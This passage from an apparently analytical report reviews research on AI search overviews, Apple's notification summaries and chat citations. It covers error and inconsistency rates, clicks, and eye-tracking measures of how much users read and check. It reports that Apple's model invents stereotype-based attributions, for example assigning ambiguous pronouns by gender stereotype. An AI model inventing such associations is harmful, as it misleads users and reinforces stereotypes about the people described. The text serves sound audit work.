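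The two answers were inconsistent in about a third of these pairs. They directly contradicted each other (for example, "safe" against "not safe") in only 1.8% of pairs, and gave different numbers in 18.7%. The remaining inconsistent pairs differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound or what conditions they attached. For questions beginning with "when", more than half of the pairs gave different numbers. A parent who asks when a baby can start doing something may see two different ages on one screen.

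The rate at which overviews and snippets disagree does not measure how often overviews are wrong. If two answers truly conflict, at least one is wrong, but it may be the snippet. Two different ages could also both be reasonable if experts disagree or babies vary. Still, a reader who sees only one answer would not know there was another.

Hu and colleagues also compared only the sentences that Google highlights, to imitate someone who scans the page, and found that inconsistency rose from 32% to 41%. Such a reader presumably often misses the conditions that reconcile two answers, so the same page can be less reliable for them than for someone who reads it all.

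Only 11% of the overviews advised readers to consult a medical professional. This is not necessarily a problem, because many questions about babies do not need a doctor, and there is no accepted standard for which ones do. Reassuringly, the researchers found no evidence that asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" biased the overview toward the answer the question implied.

For 157 searches, the audit also found an overview in the page's code that the reader could not see. These hidden overviews were worse than the visible ones. About 16% had little relevance to the question, against 1% of visible overviews, and only 31% agreed with the snippet, against 67% of visible ones. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently applies a display threshold, which held back weaker answers in this sample. The audit does not show where Google sets that threshold or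 how many good answers it also hides.

### Apple's model and ambiguous messages

Outsiders can't collect a random sample of real notifications, so the nonprofit AI Forensics wrote its own texts and fed them to Apple's on-device model through the tools Apple gives app developers. It published the results in February 2026, before iOS 27 introduced newer models.

The test of race used 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. The model summarized each version ten times, for a total of 8,000 summaries. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the summaries kept the character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white characters, 64% for Black characters, 86% for Hispanic characters and 89% for Asian characters.

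None of these summaries has to contain a false statement. If a story is about a Hispanic man, a summary that calls him Hispanic is accurate, and one that leaves out his ethnicity may be fine too. An auditor who compared the summaries with their sources one at a time would pass them all. The bias appears only across thousands of summaries, so no phone owner could notice it by checking their own notifications.

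The gender test did produce invented facts. AI Forensics built more than 70,000 short scenarios, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the pronoun ambiguous. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that 77% of the summaries assigned it to one of the two people, and 67% of those (about half of all scenarios) followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he".

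Another 900 scenarios covered other traits, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. In one, the text mentioned two clients and a positive test result without specifying whose it was, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. The model invented such an association 15% of the time, and 72% of the invented associations followed a stereotype.

Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's, invented associations in only 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of those matched a stereotype. Picking one of the two people at random would match a stereotype about half the time. With so few inventions, 59% is hard to distinguish from chance, while Apple's 72% is not. The comparison suggests that small models can make this mistake less often than Apple's did. AI Forensics compared the two only on this kind of text, so the result does not show that Gemma3-1B writes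 better summaries overall.

The researchers deliberately made the texts ambiguous and describe them as "not naturalistic notifications". AppleInsider considers this the study's biggest flaw. Because of it, neither the 77% nor the 15% is an error rate for ordinary notifications. Calculating those rates would require multiplying by the share of real messages that are ambiguous in the same way, which nobody outside Apple can measure.

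That share may not be tiny, though, because friends leave out what the other person already knows. "She failed the test" is clear to a mother with one daughter in school, but a model that sees only the last three messages has to guess who "she" is. The mother would notice a wrong guess about her own daughter, but she might well miss one about two colleagues she barely knows.

### How often overviews appear

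The number of errors people see also depends on the activation rate. Published rates range from 13.7% to 84%, mostly because the researchers ran or recorded different searches.

Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of Google searches in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded one on about 42% of searches in January and February 2026. These are the most useful figures for everyday searching because both come from searches people made for their own purposes. They suggest that AI summaries became much more common within a year. The 2026 study covered just over 1,000 Americans, recruited through a survey website, who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. People searching on phones or in other countries may see a different share.

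A few weeks later, Xu and colleagues got overviews for 13.7% of searches. More than half of their trending searches were about sports, and many were two words long, such as the names of teams or players. Two-word searches brought up an overview only 3.4% of the time, so the lower overall rate does not mean that Google had cut back. Hu and colleagues got overviews for 84% of searches, but they used only complete questions about babies and pregnancy.

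Whether a search is phrased as a question can't explain the whole difference between 13.7% and 42%. Questions made up about 8% of the trending searches. At the rates in that audit, 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else, almost 60% of people's searches would have to be questions to produce an overall rate of 42%. That seems too high, so the topic and length of the searches, and perhaps how suddenly they became popular, must matter too.

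Google can also quickly change how often AI Overviews appear. The marketing software company Ahrefs checked searches for the names of 100 global brands each week, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. Five of 98 usable searches had an overview on July 1, 2026, and 63 of 100 had one by September 30. People who search for a company's name usually just want its website, so these overviews are among the least requested.

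### Millions of wrong answers an hour

The press used Oumi's error rate to estimate the total number of wrong answers. The calculation multiplies the number of searches by the activation rate (the share of searches that show an overview) and the error rate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 42% of them show an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, Google displays about 22 million wrong answers an hour (571 million × 0.42 × 0.09). If the activation rate is 13.7%, as it is for trending searches, the total is about 7 million an hour.

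Other published totals differ mainly in the share of searches assumed to show an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes 50%. TechSpot's total of 57 million inaccurate answers an hour requires an overview on every search and a 10% error rate.

| Activation rate | Where the rate comes from | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
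|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches | 9% | 7 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 9% | 9 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 9% | 22 million |
| 50% | Chandler, assumption | 9% | 26 million |
| 100% | TechSpot, implied | 10% | 57 million |

These totals are uncertain because they combine numbers from different populations. The error rate comes from difficult trivia questions, the 42% from American desktop users, and the 5 trillion from searches worldwide, including those made only to reach a website, such as "facebook". If overviews were wrong on only 3% of ordinary searches, the 42% activation rate would also give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. Google says it shows overviews where it has high confidence in their quality, so the error rate could change as it extends them to new kinds of searches. It is reasonable to conclude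 that there are millions of wrong answers an hour, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether there are 7 million or 26 million.

These answers are also hard to identify, because Google may write a new overview for each search. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on another day and got an overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found similar instability in the sources that Google's Gemini and two other AI search systems cited, even when he repeated searches ten minutes apart. Much of this variation averages out over thousands of searches, so it does not ruin an audit. But a person who complains about a wrong overview may be unable to reproduce it, and a reader who repeats a search to check an answer may get a different one with different links.

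A count of errors also doesn't measure harm. Oumi's test found an overview that dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986. This error counts as much in the total as telling a pregnant woman that a dangerous medicine is safe would. The total includes overviews that people scrolled past without reading. It also doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which The Decoder notes Oumi did not test.

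Some harmful overviews would not be counted as errors. For example, a grader with an answer key might have accepted the liver blood test ranges that Google later removed.

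## Browsing records and a field experiment: what people do when a summary appears

The harm from wrong AI Overviews depends partly on how many readers check them. Opening a cited source is the easiest kind of checking to study, because it appears in browsing histories. Pew Research Center collected these histories from a panel of Americans in 2025. A year later, two researchers ran an experiment that hid overviews from some people but not others.

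### Pew's browsing records

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing data from March 2025 for 900 US adults. They belong to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address to make it resemble the population, and they had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. That month they visited Google results pages 91,121 times, with 68,879 distinct queries.

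The software recorded the address of each page a person visited but not what was on it. So in April the researchers ran every search again and saved any overview that appeared, with up to three of its cited sources. For each search, they then looked up which page the person had opened next in March.

| What people did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
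| Clicked a link in the search results | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to some other site | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row is simply what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

The 1% figure is rough. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) counted a click on a page that appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results as a click on the overview, which pushes the figure up. It did not count clicks on an overview's fourth or fifth source, which pushes the figure down. On a phone, an overview may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more".

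The measure of ending a session is also imprecise. It counts anyone who left the browser for at least five seconds, so the 26% includes people who got their answer, people who gave up, and people who stopped to read a text message.

Even on pages without an overview, only 15% of visits led to a click on a result, so most searchers were not opening sources before overviews arrived either.

### What the regression can and cannot rule out

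Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of searches than for others. Someone who types the name of a shop usually gets no overview and clicks through to the shop, while a person asking how many ounces are in a pound is more likely to get one and may not need to open a page anyway. This difference could make click rates lower on results pages with overviews even if nobody read the overviews.

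Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while the others stay the same. The factors were whether an overview appeared, whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how many words it had. They also gave each person a separate baseline, because some people click far more than others. Someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result.

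With these controls, the odds that a user clicked a result were roughly half as high when an overview appeared (coefficient −0.68, e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51), and the odds that the user ended the session were about 1.6 times as high (e^0.47). These figures are for queries that do not begin with a question word. For queries that do, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 times as high with an overview, apparently because people who type a question often stop after one search whether or not they get one.

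The controls describe the form of a query but not its purpose. "What year did the Titanic sink" and "What are the symptoms of lupus" both have six words, a question word, a noun and a verb, so the regression treats them alike. But the first needs only a single number, while the second could lead to an hour of reading. If Google shows overviews more often for searches like the first, part of the difference in clicks comes from the searches rather than the overviews. Chapekis and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims from these data.

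The repeat searches in April add another uncertainty, because Google may have shown an overview in April that it had not shown in March, or the reverse. If these mismatches were random, the real difference would be larger than the one in the table, because some searches would have been counted in the wrong group.

When Pew first published the study, Google said it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The criticism of the method is partly fair, for the reasons above. The criticism of the queries is weaker, because the panel members chose their own searches and Ipsos had recruited them to be representative. Still, nine hundred people is a small sample of Google's users, and Google has records of everyone's clicks.

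### Hiding overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned who saw overviews so that they could measure what the overviews caused. They built a Chrome extension that records searches and clicks and can change the results page before the user sees it. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 took part. Most of the others were ineligible, did not finish the survey, did not install the extension, or had too little browsing history. PPC Land reports that the researchers also removed 19 people who rated search quality for Google.

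Each person used the extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. It left Google unchanged for 396 people and hid every overview for 374, moving the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to the chat-based AI Mode whenever they searched.

For the group that could not see overviews, the extension also recorded which searches would have produced one. The researchers could therefore compare the same kind of search in both groups, which Pew could not do.

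According to the revised results summarized in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), overviews cut organic clicks (clicks on outside pages other than advertisements) by 39.8%. People made 0.37 such clicks per search when Google showed an overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Overviews also increased zero-click searches, in which the person opens none of the outside pages listed, by 34.5%, from 54% of searches to 73%. In the April 2026 draft, the drop in organic clicks was 38% and the rise in zero-click searches was 33%.

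These totals include clicks on the overview's own links, so the 39.8% is a net loss. People opened some cited sources, but far too few to make up for the ordinary results they no longer opened.

Further checks support the result. When a search produced no overview for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often. After the two weeks, the researchers switched the groups, hiding overviews from people who had seen them and restoring them for the others. Sen told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants had kept the extension and that the results were similar.

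Pew's figures also show a click rate 40% lower with an overview. Clicks on cited sources and on results add up to 9% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. The exact match is partly luck, since Pew compared different kinds of searches and rounded its percentages. But it suggests that the differences between searches did not explain most of Pew's result.

The two studies may also agree about cited sources. In the experiment, links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks, and Sen told Seufert that this was higher than Pew's figure of 1%. But Pew's figure is a share of visits, and it amounts to about one in nine clicks on pages with an overview. If the experiment's 8% also refers to clicks on those pages, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 overviews (0.37 × 0.08), which is more than Pew found but still rare.

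The participants were all desktop users from a survey website, a narrower group than Pew's panel. An overview can fill the whole screen on a phone, so the effect could be larger there.

### Top placement

The loss of clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. In the April draft, people made 0.60 clicks per search when the extension hid a top overview and 0.32 when it was shown, a fall of 47%. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). The first result below a top overview lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12.

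The experiment did not test whether Google could restore most of the clicks by moving overviews down the page, because Google chose the position of each overview. The searches were different to begin with. Even with overviews hidden, people clicked more on searches where Google had placed the overview lower, so a short answer may be less useful for these searches.

In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested showing only a line or two of the overview, or asking users whether they want one. Asking would turn an overview into requested output. Agarwal did not expect Google to do either without regulation.

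Overviews affected clicks most in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search in that group. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, though they had fewer of those searches to study.

Comfort with AI tools also mattered somewhat. In the April draft, participants who were comfortable using them clicked about as often as others when the extension hid overviews, but made 0.14 fewer clicks per search when overviews were visible. So the people most at ease with AI most often let an overview replace a visit to a website. They may be better at judging when an overview is enough, but the experiment did not record whether the overviews they relied on were right.

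### Almost nobody missed them

After the two weeks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any change in Google. Over 95% in both groups said no or were unsure. One group had seen ordinary Google pages, but the other had lost a feature that would have appeared at the top of roughly a third of their searches. The researchers read the comments of those who were unsure and found that none had worked out what the extension did.

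Satisfaction did not change either. On average, both groups rated Google overall, the quality of its information, and the ease of finding that information at 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching.

This conclusion is reasonable for large benefits but less certain for small ones. People took one survey, after two weeks, that covered dozens of searches. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that an overview might save a little time on each search without anyone remembering the savings at the end. The survey did detect strong dislike, however. Overall satisfaction in the AI Mode group was 1.14 points lower than in the group with ordinary Google pages, even though many of the unhappiest people had probably already dropped out.

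For oversight, the answers about noticing matter more than the ratings. Overviews changed how often people opened a website, yet most people whose overviews disappeared could not say that anything was different. They probably weren't reading overviews as a distinct kind of text that needs extra care. They may also have missed the change because Google shows overviews on only some searches, and they were used to pages without them. Either way, a warning on a help page that AI answers can be wrong is of little use to a reader who doesn't notice whether there was an AI answer.

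### Does a missing click mean a missing check?

Publishers care about clicks because visits bring them money. Oversight depends on checking, and the 39.8% figure does not mean that checking fell by 39.8%.

Before overviews, people mostly clicked on a result to get an answer, not to check one. Someone might have opened a single page about baby food and believed it without checking anything. If the same person now reads an overview based on eight pages instead, they visit one fewer website but check no less than before. They may even be better informed, if the overview is accurate.

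They do lose some protection when they skip the page, where they would see who wrote it, how old it is, and what comes before and after the number they wanted. The overview gives them the surrounding context only if the model includes it, and the model left it out for the liver blood test ranges.

A reader who gets a correct answer may also have no need to click. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, gives the example of someone who searches for the date of the next full moon, gets it and leaves. Reid runs Google's search division and was defending it against publishers, but the example is fair. Sending every such reader to an astronomy website would waste a lot of time and catch very few errors.

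At the 9% error rate from Oumi's test on difficult trivia, 90 of every 1,000 overviews Google shows would be wrong. At Pew's rate, readers would open a cited source for ten of the 1,000. If they chose those ten without knowing where the errors were, they would open a source for about one of the 90 wrong overviews. Even if they opened sources only for wrong overviews, 80 would still go unchecked by this route. A lower error rate would improve this best case, but readers would need some way to tell which overviews to doubt, and audits suggest that the tone of an answer does not help.

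People can also check an overview by comparing it with the ordinary results. They click those results on another 8% of visits, and some of these clicks are probably checks. They can also read the short extracts under the links without clicking, which browsing records cannot detect, or search again in different words. But the experiment found no clear change in the number of searches. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who did not made about five fewer, a difference well within chance. If people had made many extra searches to verify overviews, the total should have risen noticeably.

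Google responds to the fall in clicks by saying that the remaining ones are better. Reid defines a quality click as one where the person does not quickly go back, and reports that Google was sending slightly more of them than a year earlier. In the experiment, people in both groups were about equally likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about the same amount of time on the pages they opened. The clicks that overviews removed therefore do not seem to have been unusually careless. Sen acknowledged that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases.

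These measures of quality are also poor measures of checking. A person who opens a source, confirms one number and returns after eight seconds has checked successfully, but the visit would be poor under both Google's definition and the experiment's. Someone who spends ten minutes on a page because they like the writing may not have checked anything.

Even a click on a cited source can reflect either trust or doubt. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that people with more trust in AI answers clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that trust was lower when people had checked the citations. The difference may come from what the links led to. Some citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues were deliberately random, so a person who opened one would have found that it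 did not support the answer. A click may therefore come from doubt, cause it, or come from someone who already believes the answer and wants to read more.

Before the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* began, Agarwal and Sen (2026) listed the outcomes they planned to measure: clicks, scrolling, time on pages and opinions about search. The list does not include whether people ended up with the right answer. Asking participants a few factual questions about what they had searched for would have made the experiment far more informative about oversight, though it would have made them more likely to guess the experiment's purpose.

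### Links in chat answers

People also rarely open sources when they ask a chat system for an answer, though there is less evidence for this. Low click rates therefore do not seem to be specific to unprompted output.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put set questions to nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention references, so the students decided whether to look at them. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

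Twelve students is a very small group, and the systems dated from July 2025. But these students were explicitly asked to judge accuracy, unlike a person using ChatGPT at home, so the students' rates could well be higher than normal.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people research a disputed subject, such as universal health care, with a chatbot and then write a short essay. They told participants to use credible and accurate information. In the four versions of the chatbot that displayed sources, people averaged between 0.32 and 0.85 clicks per session, and most never clicked. Participants asked an average of almost five questions each, so this is about 7 to 18 clicks per 100 answers.

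The layout had a much larger effect on hovering. People moved the cursor over sources about 25 times per session when full source cards were always visible, and about four or five times when the cards stayed hidden until people opened them or pointed at a citation. Some of this hovering was probably accidental, because a large card is easy to cross with a mouse. But the cards also contained an extract from the source, so people could do a quick check without clicking. The click rate was lowest when pointing at a citation opened a preview.

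Records of ordinary use give a lower rate. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. According to PPC Land's report on an earlier version of the paper, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months. Many sessions, such as requests for help with a cover letter, involve no web sources, so people did not necessarily ignore links in the other 94.6%.

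Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey was for a publishers' association, which has an interest in a low number, but the result is close to the quarter of American households that had followed at least one link.

| Study | What people were doing | How often they followed a link |
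|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Their own Google searches that brought up an overview | Cited source opened on 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Click rate of about 12% |
| He and Liu | Researching an essay with a chatbot | 0.32 to 0.85 clicks per session |
| Shi and colleagues | Their own ChatGPT sessions | Outside website opened in 5.4% of sessions |

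The 12% and the 1% are not comparable, so they do not show that people check chat answers 12 times as often. Pew's panel members were searching for their own reasons, while the students had been told to evaluate answers. Pew counted only the first three cited sources. A Google page also has ordinary results to click, whereas the references are usually the only links in a chat. Counting every link on the page would raise Pew's figure from 1% to 9%.

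Click rates also vary a lot between studies of the same service. About 14% of all searches in Pew's data led to a click on a result or a cited source. Shi and colleagues recorded a visit to an outside website after 31.1% of Google searches, and in the experiment's April draft about 40% of searches by people with ordinary Google pages led to at least one such visit. The studies used different people, devices and definitions of a click. Because these three measurements of Google differ by a factor of almost three, a gap between one of them and a laboratory study of ChatGPT is very weak evidence of how people treat the two kinds of output.

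The experiment's AI Mode group avoids some of these problems, because the same extension recorded everyone's clicks. People sent to AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people shown ordinary Google pages. The true gap may be larger, since the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search and added up all the clicks in it. But many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or bypassed it, so those who remained were not a random sample. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the result as exploratory.

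AI Mode is also an odd example of requested output. Users normally choose to open it, but the extension sent these participants to the chatbot when they typed an ordinary search. Their behavior may be better evidence about people who get a chat answer they did not want than about people who ask for one.

None of this suggests that people who request an answer reliably follow its links, so a stricter standard for unprompted output would need another justification. However, click rates miss errors that chat users catch by asking a follow-up question. In the AI Mode results and the ChatGPT browsing records, such a conversation would look the same as one in which the person believed the first reply.

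## Eye tracking and reading studies: how much is read and which errors are caught

A browsing history can look the same whether someone studies an AI Overview for half a minute or scrolls straight past it. Eye tracking can distinguish the two cases, at least in a laboratory, but it can't show whether the reader noticed an error. To find that out, researchers have to plant known errors in a text and count how many readers catch them.

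### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates, many times a second, where on a screen a person is looking. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump to the next. People take in text almost entirely during fixations, so researchers draw boxes, called areas of interest, around parts of a page and add up the fixation time inside each box.

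Eye tracking works better for blocks of text than for single words. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) aimed for an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees with people sitting 65 centimeters from the screen, which is an error of about 6 to 9 millimeters. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at an AI answer or the first link below it, but often not which of two neighboring words they are looking at. For example, an eye tracker could show that someone looked at Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" summary, but not reliably which of the two words they lingered on.

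Eye tracking also doesn't show whether readers believe what they read, because a long look can mean interest, confusion or doubt. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the gaze, heart activity and skin responses of 40 people reading health information, and caution that such signals do not directly measure trust. Their software predicted from these signals whether a reader had reported high or low trust, and it was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

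### Where people look on a results page

Allawati and colleagues brought 36 people into a laboratory in Melbourne in late 2025. Each person did the same ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity in a year. For each task, they read a short scenario, clicked a link that ran a prewritten search, and saw a copy of a Google page with an AI Overview above ten ordinary results. They could open the results and take as long as they liked.

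People spent an average of 27.3 seconds per page looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds looking at all ten results combined, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. The overview received about 59% of the looking time and the first result 9%. In a 2020 study of pages with no answer on top, the first result received 31%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and pages, but it suggests that the overview now gets the attention that the first result used to get.

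In 27 seconds, the participants had time to read roughly two thirds of an average overview. The reported times imply that these overviews averaged about 160 words. Adults read English nonfiction at about 240 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review *How many words do we read per minute?*, so a whole overview would take about 40 seconds. Pew Research Center found a median length of only 67 words in March 2025, which would take 17 seconds to read.

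These times are probably longer than they would be at home. The participants were in a quiet room, had agreed to take part in a study of searching, and received a gift voucher. Almost three quarters had a master's degree or a doctorate. But they had no personal stake in the questions, which may have made them less careful than someone looking up their own tax bill. The researchers left out health and politics to avoid upsetting anyone, so the study can't show how people read overviews on those subjects.

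The study also can't show how people check an overview against its sources, because the researchers removed the reference links, which would have caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment. Four participants then gave the lack of cited sources as a reason to distrust the overview, but this reflects the experiment's design more than Google's overviews.

Participants could still compare the overview with the ordinary results. Of the 33 who answered written questions about trust, eight mentioned a need to check AI summaries, and some reported using the results to do so. The gaze data can't confirm this, because someone reading a result to verify the overview looks at the same text as someone reading it to find an answer.

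When people only had to find a fact, they looked at the overview for 32.9 seconds and the results for 13.5. When they had to understand a subject, they looked at the overview for 25.9 seconds and the results for 18.5, a gap that could be due to chance. People may have relied on the overview most when looking for single facts, where one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong.

An earlier eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2025) also found that overviews attracted more attention. According to the summary in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the overviews did not change how often people clicked. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment found a large drop in clicks, and it is better evidence on that point because the searches were people's own.

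### Summaries that readers left half open

Schott and colleagues studied a search engine for social scientists, whose users want to find studies and datasets, not a quick answer. They first tested two language models on ten searches. For each search, each model wrote a paragraph of up to five sentences about the top five results. Three of the researchers then compared every summary with the titles, abstracts and keywords it was based on.

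They judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries correct, four partially correct and one incorrect. They judged two of Llama 4 Scout's summaries correct and eight partially correct. The errors fell into six categories.

| Type of error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or unsupported description of a study | 3 | 3 |
| Guess about how a study relates to the search | 3 | 0 |
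| Result left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Formatting or language problem | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |

Ten searches are too few to establish an error rate, and both models are now old. The error categories are more useful because some errors are easier for a reader to notice than others. A reader can catch a wrong study number by looking it up, but has to compare the summary with the whole list to notice a missing result.

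The researchers then gave 30 social scientists and students two search tasks of up to ten minutes each, one with summaries by GPT-4o mini and one without. The page showed the first four lines of each summary, about half the text, and participants could click to see the rest. They expanded a summary an average of 0.97 times per task and reworded their search 4.27 times, which makes about five searches per task. If each search produced a new summary, participants expanded fewer than one in five.

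Omissions are even harder to notice when half the text is hidden. Someone who sees only four lines can't tell whether the model left out the fifth study or mentioned it further down. One participant told the researchers about the whole feature, "I didn't notice it".

Participants rarely expanded the summaries, but this does not prove that they read carelessly. Schott and colleagues suggest that four lines may have been enough to judge whether a search was on the right track, and the abstracts were available below for anyone who wanted more. On average, participants clicked on 3.83 results when they had summaries and 4.67 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence were all slightly better with summaries, but not to a statistically significant degree. Mental demand was lower with summaries (p = 0.04), but this was one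 of six exploratory comparisons, and one such result can easily occur by chance. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference.

The study did not record whether anyone noticed an error in the summaries, even though the same model had made mistakes in half of its test summaries. Schott and colleagues recommend that software check each summary before it appears, which works even if no reader opens the second half. They suggest, for example, confirming that the summary mentions all five results and that every study number exists.

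### Scroll depth and cursor movements

Search marketers have studied larger groups with cruder measures. In *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, published by the marketing newsletter Growth Memo, 70 Americans each did eight Google searches while thinking aloud. Those who looked at an overview for at least five seconds scrolled through a median of 30% of its height. Growth Memo concludes that most people stop after the top third.

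However, it also gives an average scroll depth of 75%, and the two figures can't both be right. If half of the depths are 30% or less and the other half are at most 100%, the average can't be higher than 65%. The average is more likely to be wrong, because the study's averages for different kinds of search range from 34% for discount codes to 54% for how-to questions.

The study also reports that 88% of users clicked "show more" on an overview, whereas the social scientists rarely expanded anything. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a person who expands one overview out of six could count toward the 88%, while the academic study counted expansions per task. Thinking aloud also gives people a reason to explore the page, since they need something to comment on. Two sponsors of the 88% study sell links and visibility in AI answers, and they benefit if companies believe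 that only the top of an overview gets read.

Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) suggests more careful reading. It uses cursor positions, recorded once a second, from American users of a marketing tool. In searches for information, 45% of people were still active on the results page after 21 seconds if it had an AI overview, compared with 22% if it did not. For people who had typed a brand name or web address, the figures were 46% and 12%.

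These longer stays fit the laboratory finding that people spend about half a minute on an overview. But, as with click rates, some of the difference may come from the kinds of searches that bring up an overview. For instance, a company whose name brings up an overview might be in the news, which would give people more reason to linger.

Eric Van Buskirk, who wrote the article, interprets the cursor movements as careful comparison. The cursor was still 44% of the time when there was an overview and 29% of the time when there wasn't. Among people who scrolled back up at all, the median share of scrolling that went upward was 47.5% with an overview and 27% without one. Anyone who scrolls down a page and returns to the top will have a share of 50%, whether they went back to compare the overview with a link or to type a new search. A still cursor could belong to someone reading or to someone looking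 at their phone. Van Buskirk acknowledges that cursor position is a poor guide to gaze when people are distracted. He also directed the Growth Memo study, so the two sources are not independent.

Indig (2026), in *Users behave differently in AI Overviews vs. AI Mode*, draws on a study of the same size and concludes that overviews encourage people to compare results, while the chat-based AI Mode leads them to accept the answer. If so, people check these chat answers less than overviews they didn't ask for. This may simply be because an overview has ten other results below it, while a chat answer has much less around it to compare.

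### Headlines, shared links and news alerts

*The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that are the closest match to AI summaries in the much older research on skimming. In the first, people read whole articles under headlines that were not false but stressed a minor point. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year after falling by 10% over a decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise and others saw one about the decline.

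A misleading headline on a factual article made it harder for readers to remember details that did not fit the headline, though they still drew mostly sound conclusions. On opinion articles, such as one about genetically modified food, misleading headlines distorted readers' conclusions too. The headline apparently influenced how people interpreted the text, and they did not fully correct this first impression as they read on.

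This finding applies fairly well to an email summary above a thread or an overview above search results, because there too the short text comes before the fuller one. It suggests that opening the original does not completely undo a misleading summary. But Ecker and colleagues tested misplaced emphasis, and a summary that invents an arrest might be easier to correct, since the article would directly contradict it.

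Evidence on shared links applies to AI output only by analogy. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that people made about 75% of shares without clicking on the link first. Many people are evidently willing to pass on a story after seeing only a headline and a short preview. However, sharing a story does not prove that someone believes it, and they may have read it elsewhere.

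News alerts look almost exactly like notification summaries. In *The Effects of Mobile Push Notifications on News Consumption and Learning*, Stroud, Peacock and Curry (2020) found that people sometimes learned facts from the alerts on their phones. People could presumably learn false claims the same way. But journalists wrote those alerts, and the study did not test whether people would doubt a false alert or one with an AI label.

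### One-line labels and detailed ones

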